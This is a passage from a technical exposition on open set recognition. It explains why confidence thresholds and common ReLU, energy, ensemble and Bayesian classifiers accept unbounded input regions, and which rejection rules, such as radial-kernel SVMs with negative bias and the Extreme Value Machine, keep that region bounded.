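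The argument so far concerns the features that enter the last layer. The earlier layers can transform inputs nonlinearly, so a region that is unbounded in feature space might correspond to a bounded set of inputs. Beise and colleagues prove that in a narrow network, where no layer has more units than the input has dimensions, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded in input space. The theorem covers continuous, strictly monotonic activation functions and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

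Part of the reason is easy to see with ReLU. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so making that input more negative changes nothing in later layers, and the label stays the same along that whole path. A narrow network therefore can't give a negative score at the centre of a square and a positive score all around its edge. When inputs have a limited range, as pixel values do, the regions that share a label extend to the edge of that range instead of to infinity.

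A network with layers wider than its input can confine a class to a bounded region of input space, and many image networks have early layers this wide. The covering proof still applies to these networks, so they cannot bound every class.

### The closed-world assumption in Bayes' rule

The same problem appears when a classifier works with probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a known class $C_k$ after seeing the input $x$, called the posterior, as

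$$P(C_k\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid C_k)\,P(C_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}p(x\mid C_j)\,P(C_j)}.$$

Here $p(x\mid C_k)$ measures how typical $x$ is of the class, $P(C_k)$ is how common the class is, and the sum runs over the $M$ known classes. Dividing by this sum assumes that every input comes from one of those classes. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Extreme Value Machine* that if $\Omega$ unknown classes can also appear, the correct posterior must account for them. The denominator then needs another $\Omega$ terms of the form $p(x\mid U_i)\,P(U_i)$. Nobody can compute these terms, because there are no examples of the unknown classes to estimate them from. Boult and colleagues make the same argument in *Learning and the Unknown*.

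Suppose that at the raccoon's features the term for dogs is 3 in a million, the term for cats is 1 in a million, and the terms for frogs and birds are close to zero. The closed posterior for "dog" is 75%. If raccoons contribute a term of 96 in a million, the correct posterior is 3%. The closed formula cannot reveal the difference because it depends only on the ratios between the known terms. If the dog and cat terms were both a thousand times smaller, the raccoon would look far less like either animal, but the posterior would still be 75%. Dividing by the sum of the known terms removes their overall size, which could have indicated something new.

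A developer could fill the gap with a guess, such as one constant term for all unknown classes. A constant of 4 in a million lowers the posterior for "dog" to 37.5%, while one a hundred times smaller leaves it at 74%. Either guess may be reasonable, but the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. Scheirer and colleagues met the same difficulty when they defined open space risk. They acknowledged that a definition could include how common the classes are, but this would require further assumptions because the frequencies and distributions of the unknown classes are unknown.

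Normalizing over the known classes is fine when the list of classes is complete. Mendes Júnior and colleagues describe a forensic case in which the list may be incomplete. Investigators want to know which of a few suspects' cameras took a photograph. A closed classifier will assign the photograph to one of these cameras even if it came from a camera that nobody seized, and the classifier's posterior is valid only if the right camera is on the list.

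### Adding a reject output

The simplest reason a closed classifier cannot reject unknown inputs is that it has no output for "unknown". This can do harm in the systems that *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) considers, which recognize a transmitter by the quirks of its hardware. A closed classifier matches an attacker's device to the legitimate device with the closest features, and so lets the attacker in.

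Adding a reject output does not fully solve the problem, because a system can have one and still accept inputs from an unbounded region.

If the mean at the origin in the five-mean example represents "other", the system rejects the small diamond in the middle and accepts everything else, however far away. Moving the "other" mean doesn't fix this. Unless all the weight vectors are identical, their hull has at least two corners, and the weight vector for "other" can be at only one of them. Some known class is at another corner and has an unbounded region. A single "other" class with a linear logit therefore cannot bound the accepted region, however many background examples it is trained on.

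Several reject outputs together can bound the accepted region. If the class at the origin is the only known class and the four outer means all stand for "other", the accepted region is the diamond. In $d$ dimensions, a convex hull with an interior has at least $d+1$ corners, and every corner would have to be a reject output, so a network with 512 features would need at least 513 reject outputs.

Another common design gives each known class its own yes-or-no classifier and rejects an input when every answer is no. If these classifiers are linear, each one accepts a half-space. Scheirer and colleagues note that this is also true of a linear one-class support vector machine, which trains on only positive examples.

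Curved decision boundaries don't guarantee a bounded accepted region either. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel adds a bias to a sum of contributions from its training examples. Each contribution fades to zero with distance from its example, so only the bias remains far from all the data. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that if the bias is positive, the machine accepts everything beyond some distance, in every direction. They observe that both signs occur in ordinary use, because training fits the bias to the data. In a system with one such machine per class, a single positive bias makes the accepted region unbounded.

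*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) restates the theorem on narrow networks as a similar limit on thresholds. If a ReLU network has a single output, at least two input dimensions, and no hidden layer wider than the input, the set of inputs on either side of any threshold is empty or unbounded. When a developer uses such a network to score how familiar an input looks, raising the threshold cannot make the accepted region bounded without making it empty.

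Some rejection scores do bound the accepted region. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) analyses a score for classifiers trained to cluster each class around a fixed prototype, with the prototypes at balanced positions in feature space. The region this score accepts contains one finite union of balls and lies inside another, and the paper gives the balls' centres explicitly. A system that uses the score therefore rejects everything beyond some distance in every direction.

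## Why does a confidence threshold not solve the problem?

Softmax confidence measures how far the top class leads the other known classes, not how close an input is to the training data. It usually rises as an input moves away from the data. A confidence threshold therefore rejects inputs near the borders between classes but usually still accepts an unbounded region.

### Doubt between known classes

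In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should reject an input instead of labelling it. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $t$, and a right label has no loss. If the top class has probability $p$, labelling the input has an average loss of $1-p$, so the classifier should reject the input whenever $p$ is below $1-t$. Chow proved that no other rule has a lower average loss. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct, which requires a complete list of classes.

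With $t=0.2$, Chow's rule correctly rejects the raccoon at (4, 3), but it does so because the raccoon's features fall between those of a dog and a cat, so the classifier gives "dog" only 73%. A second raccoon at (8, 1) is farther from all four training photographs, yet the classifier labels it "dog" with 99.9% confidence. An animal at (2, 2) is closer to the training data than either raccoon, but the classifier's confidence is only 49%. Chow's rule therefore accepts the most distant of the three inputs and rejects the other two.

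### Confidence along a ray

Take two classes with a straight border between them, and suppose the gap between their logits is half the distance $d$ from the border. The softmax confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/2}},$$

which is 0.73 at distance 2 and 0.99995 at distance 20. The first raccoon's confidence would rise in the same way, from 73% to 99.995%, if all its features were ten times larger.

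A threshold $\tau$ rejects every point closer to the border than $2\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ and accepts every point beyond that distance. The distance is 4.4 for a threshold of 0.9, 9.2 for 0.99 and 13.8 for 0.999, so each additional nine in the threshold widens the rejected band by about 4.6 on each side. A threshold of one would reject every input in exact arithmetic. In standard double precision, however, the confidence rounds to one once the logit gap reaches about 37, so this threshold would accept only the inputs farthest from the border.

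The same thing happens with more classes. If a class's weight vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the weight vectors, and no other class has the same vector, then there is a direction in which its score exceeds every other class's score by an amount that grows without limit. Its confidence approaches one in that direction, so its accepted region is unbounded for every threshold below one.

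Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. In the two-class example, dividing by 10 lowers the confidence at distance 20 to 0.73, but the confidence at distance 200 is still 0.99995.

### ReLU networks far from the data

The borders between classes in a deep ReLU network can bend, but only finitely many times. For any input, each hidden unit is either on and passes its value along, or off and outputs zero. The network computes a single linear function over all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern. With $N$ hidden units there are at most $2^N$ patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many pieces, each of them convex.

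Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost any input $x$, a ReLU network's softmax confidence on $tx$ approaches one as $t$ grows. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within any one of the network's linear pieces.

The proof first follows the ray from the origin through $x$. A straight line that leaves a convex piece cannot return to it, so the ray changes pieces only finitely many times and ends in a piece that extends to infinity. In that last piece, the logit of class $k$ is

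$$t\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and bias of the class in that piece. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ pulls ahead of every rival in proportion to $t$, and softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches one. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie.

Hein and colleagues call the condition on the weights very weak, and find it hard to imagine a trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The output is constant where all the units of one layer are off. The confidence then stays the same for the rest of the ray, so a threshold accepts or rejects all of that part. This exception hardly matters in a wide network. If each of 100 units were independently as likely to be on as off, the probability that all of them were off in a random direction would be $2^{-100}$.

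To test the theorem, they generated images of random noise and scaled up the pixel values until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range and the scaled images exceed it. But when they clipped the pixels back into that range, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset.

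The same paper gives a counterexample from outside the ReLU family. A radial basis function network computes each logit like a support vector machine with that kernel, but without the bias: $f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$. Far from the data, all the logits therefore approach zero and the $K$ classes become equally likely. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

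$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{\alpha}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the coefficients $\alpha_{kl}$ differ between classes. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=100$, the confidence cannot exceed 0.5 at any point more than 2.03 from all the training data. For such a network, a confidence threshold of 0.5 does bound the accepted region.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to correct ReLU networks through training. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalizes the network's highest class probability on each one. The stronger version, called ACET, first searches near each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident, then penalizes the confidence on that variant.

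ACET hardly changed the error rate on the known classes. It reduced the share of clipped noise images with more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, and to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, though half of the noise images remained overconfident on SVHN. The theorem still applies to the retrained networks, and scaling up the noise still produced 99.9% confidence every time. The median scaling factor needed to do so rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and to about $3\times10^{15}$ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. ACET reduced overconfidence on images that the network could receive in practice, but it did not bound the accepted region outside their range.

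### A background class

The theorem still applies with a fifth output for "other". Along almost every ray, one of the five outputs approaches probability one. The accepted region is bounded only if that output is "other" in every direction.

A single "other" class with a linear logit cannot do this, but a network with a hidden layer can. Suppose the four-animal classifier gets an "other" output with the logit

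$$2(|x_1|+|x_2|)-8,$$

which takes four ReLU units to compute. At the dog photograph this logit is 0, against 4 for "dog". At the first raccoon it is 6, against 4 for "dog", so the system rejects the raccoon. In every direction "other" grows at least twice as fast as any animal's logit, and no point more than 8 from the origin gets a known label.

Ordinary training does not favour these hand-picked weights, because no background example lies far enough out to affect which class scores highest there. A network with a background class can have a bounded accepted region, but ordinary training does not guarantee one.

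### One sigmoid per class

A sigmoid output, $1/(1+e^{-l})$, turns each logit $l$ into a separate probability, so, unlike with softmax, all the classes can score low at once. This helps with inputs that resemble none of the known classes, as long as their logits are low.

For the four-animal classifier, a threshold of 0.95 on the sigmoid output for "dog" accepts every point with $x_1$ above 2.94, a half-plane that is larger than the original wedge. An input at (400, 300) gets a probability of almost one for both "dog" and "cat".

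Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, prove that the sigmoid is a "directional" abating function, meaning that it falls as an input moves against the weight vector and rises as the input moves the opposite way. They give each class its own small ReLU network, which allows more complicated decision boundaries, and then calibrate its output.

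They say the resulting model minimizes open space risk, but they have changed the definition of open space. Under their definition, a point counts as open space only if the system accepts it with a score lower than those of the known training examples, allowing for a margin. A raccoon far out in the dog direction has a higher dog score than any real dog, so it never counts as open space, however far it is from the data. The model can therefore have a low risk under this definition and still accept an unbounded region.

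### Largest-logit and energy scores

A system can also threshold the largest logit, before softmax. In the four-animal example, the largest logit is the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$. A system that accepts inputs whose largest logit is above 3 accepts the whole plane except a square around the origin.

The energy score combines all the logits. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper, gives it as

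$$E(x)=-T\ln\sum_{c}e^{l_c(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, and high energy indicates an unknown input. With $T=1$, the energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. It therefore keeps the overall size of the terms, which softmax divides away. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates the benefit with a known image and a house number from outside the training classes. Their softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to separate.

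*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes energy as more reliable than raw softmax or logit scores, which are prone to overconfidence. But far from the data, energy has the same weakness as the largest logit. With $K$ classes and $T=1$, the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most $\ln K$, which is 1.39 for four classes. In the four-animal example, the negative energy is 4.04 for the dog photograph and 4.31 for the first raccoon, so by this score the raccoon looks more familiar than the dog.

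If the logits are linear, neither score can bound the accepted region, because a logit that falls in one direction rises in the opposite one. A network with hidden layers could make every logit fall in every direction, and this is consistent with the ReLU theorem, which covers only the differences between logits. But the usual training loss does not encourage this. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not determine the overall level of the logits, which the energy score depends on.

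### Dropout and ensembles

An ensemble trains several networks on the same task and averages their probabilities. Dropout can approximate this with a single network by running it several times with different units switched off at random. With both methods, disagreement between the predictions suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Each run is a ReLU network, so it usually gives nearly all the probability to one class when the input is far from the training data. The average probability of a class then approaches the fraction of runs that choose it. If four of five runs choose "dog", the confidence levels off at 0.8. If all five do, it approaches one and every measure of disagreement approaches zero.

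Suppose five copies of the four-animal classifier have their borders rotated by −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees. They disagree only within 10 degrees of the four original borders, which covers 80 of the 360 degrees. In the other 78% of directions all five agree, so any threshold below one accepts inputs arbitrarily far out in those directions.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that a network's predictions converge to fixed values as a single feature grows without limit, provided that every logit depends on every feature within each linear piece. They extend the result to ensembles and variational methods, which average over an approximate distribution of weights, and to several measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the variance between runs. They conclude that such models cannot reliably detect inputs unlike the training data.

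Even if the uncertainty converges along a ray, it could settle at a high level, and the system would then reject everything beyond some point on the ray. For a single softmax network, the theorem by Hein and colleagues rules this out in almost every direction. For an ensemble, the level depends on whether the members disagree, and training them on the same data does not make them disagree everywhere far from it.

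### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages its predictions over these distributions. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses this approach for two classes, using a Gaussian distribution over the weights. A Laplace approximation can provide this distribution without retraining, by estimating its spread from the curvature of the training loss.

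If the logit gap has mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation gives the confidence as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}},\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v}}.$$

Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to distance and $v$ to its square. The numerator and denominator of $z$ therefore grow at the same rate, and the confidence levels off below one. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this happens even when only the last layer is Bayesian. In that case the limiting value of $|z|$ is at most

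$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean weight vector and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

Keeping confidence below one does not by itself bound the accepted region. With $\lVert\mu\rVert=5$ and $\lambda_{\min}=0.01$, the cap on confidence is within $10^{-34}$ of one. More importantly, the cap applies to every input, whether near the training data or far from it, because $|m|$ is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert$ times the length of the feature vector, and $v$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}$ times the square of that length. A threshold above the cap would therefore reject everything, including the training data. The theorem does not guarantee that a threshold below the cap bounds the accepted region.

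If the layers that compute the features have no biases, no threshold can bound the accepted region without rejecting every input. Multiplying an input by $t$ multiplies $m$ by $t$ and $v$ by $t^2$, so $|z|$ never falls as the input moves away from the origin along a ray. An accepted input therefore stays accepted however far out it moves.

In a network with biases, confidence can be higher near the data than far away, and in experiments it often is. Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks on noise images scaled by a factor of 2,000. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with a Bayesian last layer had an average confidence of 17.4% on the noise and 92.8% on real test images. On MNIST, the same method gave 99.9% on the noise and 98.4% on real digits, so a threshold strict enough to reject that noise would also have rejected most of the digits. Making all the layers Bayesian and using a more detailed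 approximation lowered the average confidence on the MNIST noise to 55.6%.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the remaining problem to the quadratic growth of the variance. They add a random function, built from infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance is negligible near the data but grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The denominator of $z$ then outgrows the numerator, so the confidence falls towards $1/C$ for $C$ classes.

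The table shows the three models applied to the two-class example. The Bayesian weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the extension adds a variance of $0.01\,d^3/3$.

| Distance from the border | Fixed weight | Bayesian weight | Bayesian weight with cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

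A threshold of 0.75 accepts every input beyond distance 2.2 with the fixed weight, and every input beyond 3.0 with the Bayesian weight. With the cubic variance, it accepts only inputs at distances between 3.1 and about 83.

The extension bounds the accepted region in general, at least under the approximations used in its proof. The mean logits of a ReLU network grow at most linearly with distance, while the added variance grows with the cube of distance in every direction. So for any threshold above $1/C$, the system rejects every input beyond some distance.

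Hein and colleagues had concluded that no technique working on a ReLU classifier's output could identify these far-away inputs, and that only a change of architecture would help. This would be too strong as a claim about all uncertainty methods, because the cubic extension works on a network that is already trained. However, the extension does change the model by adding infinitely many features. The ordinary Bayesian last layer is a smaller change but provides a weaker guarantee.

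### Distant inputs in recent models

The ReLU argument still appears in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which describes the outermost linear pieces of a network as extending indefinitely because no data lie beyond them to produce another border. In one experiment, networks of fixed width learned the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. More training points reduced the error by almost a factor of ten, but the number of bends barely changed. The extra data improved where the networks placed their bends inside the interval but did not constrain the learned function outside it.

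Tabular foundation models, which read a labelled table and predict labels for new rows without retraining, can behave differently. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows that, in the limiting case, the model draws equally on all the table's rows when a new row is very unlike them, so all such new rows get the same prediction. A threshold then accepts all of them or none, depending on how confident that prediction is. The proof assumes a single layer, while the models in use have several, and the paper presents the result as the end point of a trend.

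Distance from the training data can also grow in ordinary use. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict a patient's disease stage from brain scans and the time of the visit. They prove that ReLU classifiers become overconfident when time alone keeps increasing. Their training data ended in 2008, and their later test set, with only 103 observations, began in 2016. A Bayesian last layer substantially improved the long-term predictions. The patients still belonged to one of the three known stages, so rejecting them for being far from the training data would have reduced coverage without catching any unknown class.

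### Thresholds that work in tests

Confidence thresholds do reject many unknown inputs. Hein and colleagues set a threshold at which their ordinary MNIST network accepted 95% of real digits. It accepted only 12.1% of clothing images and 0.3% of greyscale photographs, but 37.4% of handwritten letters.

These results are compatible with an unbounded accepted region, because they reflect only where the test images landed. Many unknown inputs produce small or conflicting logits, so they land close to a border between classes, where a threshold rejects them. Whether the threshold rejects inputs that land elsewhere depends on the shape of the accepted region, and a test set may contain few such inputs.

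A threshold that rejects noise can still fail on inputs chosen to raise the network's confidence. At that threshold, the same network rejected essentially all of the noise images, on which its average confidence was 46%. Hein and colleagues then searched for variants of the noise on which the network was more confident, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The variants still looked nothing like digits, but the network accepted all of them, with an average confidence that rounded to 100%.

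## Which rejection rules keep the accepted region bounded?

A rejection rule keeps the accepted region bounded if, beyond some finite distance from the training data, the score never exceeds the threshold in any direction. For a rule that accepts $x$ when its score $s(x)$ is above a threshold $\tau$, this means that some finite $R$ satisfies

$$s(x)\le\tau\quad\text{whenever }\lVert x-x_i\rVert>R\text{ for every training example }x_i.$$

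A score that falls with distance may not meet this condition. If the score at distance $r$ from the nearest training example is $0.6+0.4e^{-r}$, it falls as $r$ grows but stays above 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts every input. The accepted region can also be unbounded when every ray from the data ends in rejection, because the distance at which this happens may have no upper limit. Suppose a system accepts inputs where $x_2$ differs from $x_1^2$ by less than 1. These inputs form a band that extends to infinity, even though every ray from the origin eventually leaves it.

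### Support vector machines with a radial kernel

A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel accepts an input as its positive class when

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b$$

is above zero. Here $y_i$ is 1 for positive training examples and −1 for negative ones, $\alpha_i\ge0$ is a learned weight, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly an example's contribution fades with distance. The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors.

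Because only the bias remains far from the data, a positive bias makes the accepted region unbounded and a negative one bounds it. If $b$ is negative and $A$ is the total weight of the positive support vectors, the sum is at most $Ae^{-\gamma r^2}$ at distance $r$ from the nearest support vector. The machine therefore rejects every point for which

$$r>\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{A}{|b|}}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, $A=10$ and $b=-0.5$, this distance is 1.73. If $b$ is 0.5 instead, the machine accepts every point beyond it, because ordinary training gives the negative support vectors the same total weight as the positive ones. Mendes Júnior and colleagues base their open set method on this link between the sign of the bias and the accepted region.

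When $b$ is exactly zero, whether the accepted region is bounded depends on how the support vectors are arranged. As an input moves away in some direction, every support vector's contribution shrinks, but that of the one farthest out in that direction shrinks most slowly and eventually outweighs the rest. If a positive support vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the support vectors, it is the farthest one in a whole range of directions, so the accepted region is unbounded. For example, with one dog, one frog and equal weights, the machine accepts the half-plane closer to the dog. The accepted region is bounded if every support vector on the surface of the hull is negative.

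Rounding complicates the case of zero bias. In double precision, $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ becomes zero once $\gamma r^2$ exceeds about 745. With $\gamma=1$, the computed value of $f$ is exactly zero at every point more than 27.3 from all the support vectors. A program rejects all these points if it tests for $f(x)>0$ and accepts them if it tests for $f(x)\ge0$.

### How often is the bias negative?

Mendes Júnior and colleagues counted the signs of the biases on 22 datasets, using two common ways of building a multiclass system from two-class machines. One-against-all training builds one machine per class to separate that class from all the others, while one-against-one training builds one for each pair of classes.

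| Share of machines with a negative bias | One-against-all | One-against-one |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the 22 datasets | 98.50% | 50.30% |
| Lowest dataset | 93.33% | 26.40% |
| Highest dataset | 100% | 69.25% |

The one-against-one average is what we would expect from symmetry. In a machine that separates dogs from cats, either class could be the positive one, and swapping them reverses the sign of the bias, so exactly one of the two choices makes a nonzero bias negative. The departures from half on individual datasets may come from the order in which each dataset lists its classes.

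Mendes Júnior and colleagues informally explain the behavior of the one-against-all machines by noting that the negative examples tend to surround the positive ones, since they are more numerous and come from several classes. Their artificial example has a ring-shaped class that encloses two compact ones. The machines for the two enclosed classes had negative biases, but the machine for the ring had a positive one because no other class lay outside it.

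Although 98.5% of the machines have a negative bias, a system with even one positive bias accepts everything far away. If the signs were independent, all the biases would be negative in about 86% of ten-class systems but only 22% of 100-class systems.

### Pushing the bias below zero

The open-set support vector machine, called SSVM or OSSVM in different versions of the paper by Mendes Júnior and colleagues, adds one term to the usual training objective:

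$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\xi_i+\lambda b.$$

The first term favours a wide margin, and the second penalizes training examples that violate the margin by amounts $\xi_i$. The new term, $\lambda b$, favours a lower bias. It changes only one constraint in the equations that determine the weights, replacing the usual $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i=0$ with $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i=\lambda$. The positive examples therefore have more total weight than the negative ones, and the bias falls.

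A machine trained on one dog and one frog shows the effect exactly. Let $k$ be the kernel value between the two examples, and suppose both lie on the margin, so that $f$ is 1 at the dog and −1 at the frog:

$$\alpha_{\text{dog}}-k\,\alpha_{\text{frog}}+b=1,\qquad k\,\alpha_{\text{dog}}-\alpha_{\text{frog}}+b=-1.$$

Adding the two equations and substituting $\alpha_{\text{dog}}-\alpha_{\text{frog}}=\lambda$ gives

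$$b=-\frac{\lambda(1+k)}{2}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, the bias is zero and the machine accepts a half-plane. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the bias negative. For the dog at (4, 0) and the frog at (−4, 0), with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the bias is −0.25. The accepted region then extends about 4 units from the dog away from the frog and 3.5 units towards the frog. The half-plane included both raccoons, but the machine now accepts only the first, at (4, 3), and rejects the second, at (8, 1).

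The setting $C$ caps every weight, so $\lambda$ cannot exceed $C$ times the number of positive examples. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that if $C$ is at least 1, some $\lambda$ below this limit makes the bias negative. To find a suitable value, they try several on part of the training data and discard every model whose bias is not negative. A value that works on part of the data could still fail on all of it, in which case they would retrain with a larger $\lambda$. They never had to do so in their experiments, but they acknowledge that they have no proof that the chosen value will work. In practice, a developer can simply check the sign after training, since the bound depends only on the finished machine. (The widely used LibSVM library stores $-b$ instead of $b$, so there the stored number must be positive.)

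The method also requires a kernel whose value approaches zero as distance increases. The rational quadratic and inverse multiquadric kernels meet this requirement as well, but a linear kernel does not.

### Compact abating probability

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) introduced a more general idea, the compact abating probability model, in which the probability of belonging to a class falls as an input moves from the known data towards open space. A score is abating if it falls this way in every direction. If the score at distance $r$ from the nearest training example never exceeds some function $A(r)$ that decreases to zero, any threshold above zero bounds the accepted region.

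The same paper describes the W-SVM, a support vector machine that uses a Weibull distribution to turn its scores into probabilities. (The Weibull is a standard distribution for extreme values, such as the smallest or largest in a sample.) According to the project page at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, the W-SVM combines a probability of inclusion, a probability of exclusion and a one-class model. In *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) use only the probability of inclusion in their PI-SVM, which they fit to the positive training data at the decision boundary.

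Mendes Júnior and colleagues list the W-SVM among the methods that guarantee a bounded accepted region, but not the PI-SVM. The difference comes from the W-SVM's one-class model. With a radial kernel, this model sums contributions from positive examples and compares the total with a positive constant, so it rejects everything far away. The PI-SVM calculates its probability from the score of an ordinary two-class machine. If that machine has a positive bias $b$, its score levels off at $b$ in every direction, and the probability levels off too. With a threshold below that probability, the PI-SVM accepts everything far from the data.

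In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult extend the guarantee to combinations of models. Suppose that $M_1,\dots,M_\eta$ are compact abating models for a class, and that a system uses the weighted sum

$$M(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{\eta}c_j M_j(x),\qquad 0\le c_j\le1.$$

The theorem states that suitable thresholds can keep the open space risk of $M$ as low as desired, even at zero. The proof sets each model's score to zero outside a compact region around the known examples. The sum of the scores can be positive only where at least one score is, so the accepted region lies inside a finite union of compact regions, which is itself compact. The same argument works if the system takes the maximum of the scores instead of their sum.

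The region can be bounded even when some weights are negative, as long as the weights are fixed and the threshold is above zero. If every $M_j$ fades to zero, so does any fixed combination of them. The radial kernel machine is an example, since its negative support vectors have negative weights. The argument does not cover weights that grow as the input moves away.

Bendale and Boult use the theorem to add rejection to the nearest-mean classifier. Their Nearest Non-Outlier rule gives class $i$ a score proportional to

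$$1-\frac{\lVert W^\top x-W^\top\mu_i\rVert}{\tau},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the class mean, $W$ is a learned linear transformation and $\tau$ is a cut-off distance. The system accepts an input if its best score is positive. In the transformed space, the accepted region is a ball of radius $\tau$ around each mean. If $W$ leaves the features of the four-animal example unchanged and $\tau$ is 3.5, the system accepts the first raccoon, which is 3 units from the dog, and rejects the second, which is 4.1 units away.

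The rule uses the same $\tau$ for every class. Bendale and Boult chose it by treating some training classes as unknown and looking for the best balance between accepting known inputs and rejecting the rest. The value of $\tau$ affects how well the system works, but any finite value bounds the accepted region in the transformed space.

### The Extreme Value Machine

The Extreme Value Machine of Rudd and colleagues gives each training example its own accepted ball, whose size depends on how close the other classes are. For each training example $x_i$, the method finds the nearest examples from other classes and halves their distances. Half the distance to a rival is where a border midway between the two examples would lie. The method then fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances, and scores a new input $x$ by

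$$\Psi_i(x)=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right),$$

where the fitted scale $\lambda_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$ determine how far the score extends and how sharply it falls. This $\lambda_i$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ of the open-set support vector machine. The score of a class is the highest $\Psi_i(x)$ among its training examples, and the system rejects the input if no class scores at least $\delta$.

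The accepted region is a finite union of balls, because $\Psi_i(x)\ge\delta$ exactly when $x$ lies within

$$\lambda_i\left(\ln\frac1\delta\right)^{1/\kappa_i}$$

of $x_i$. With $\lambda_i=3$, $\kappa_i=4$ and $\delta=0.1$, the radius is 3.7. The first raccoon scores 0.37 against the dog photograph and the second scores 0.03, so the system accepts the first and rejects the second. Raising $\delta$ to 0.5 shrinks the radius to 2.7, and the system then rejects both.

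To save memory, Rudd and colleagues discard a training example if another example of its class gives it a score above a set level, 0.5 in their experiments. They call the remaining examples extreme vectors. Discarding examples can shrink the accepted region but not enlarge it, because each class's score is then the maximum over fewer examples.

Rudd and colleagues justify the Weibull form with the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which states that suitably rescaled maxima of independent samples can converge to only three families of distributions. They argue that half-distances cannot fall below zero, so their minima must follow the Weibull. But lognormal values, for example, also stay above zero, and their minima follow a different one of the three families. Even if the Weibull were the wrong choice, the accepted region would still be bounded, because any function that falls to zero with distance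 would bound it.

The theorem also doesn't provide information about unknown classes. The fitted scale depends on the distances between known classes, so the ball around a dog photograph can be large simply because training included no similar class. In the four-animal example, the classes nearest the dog are the cat and the bird, at a half-distance of 2.8. If the system had been trained only on dogs and frogs, the nearest half-distance would be 4, and the system would accept a wider region around the same photograph.

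The bound also requires $\delta > 0$, because $\Psi_i$ never reaches zero. Rudd and colleagues' experiment on letters of the alphabet followed an earlier protocol that set $\delta$ to half the openness of the test. With 15 known letters and all 26 in the test, $\delta$ was about 0.07. With no unknown letters in the test, openness is zero, so $\delta$ is zero and the system accepts every input. Under this protocol, the threshold therefore depends on the number of unknown classes, which a developer would not know in ordinary use.

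### Distance ratios

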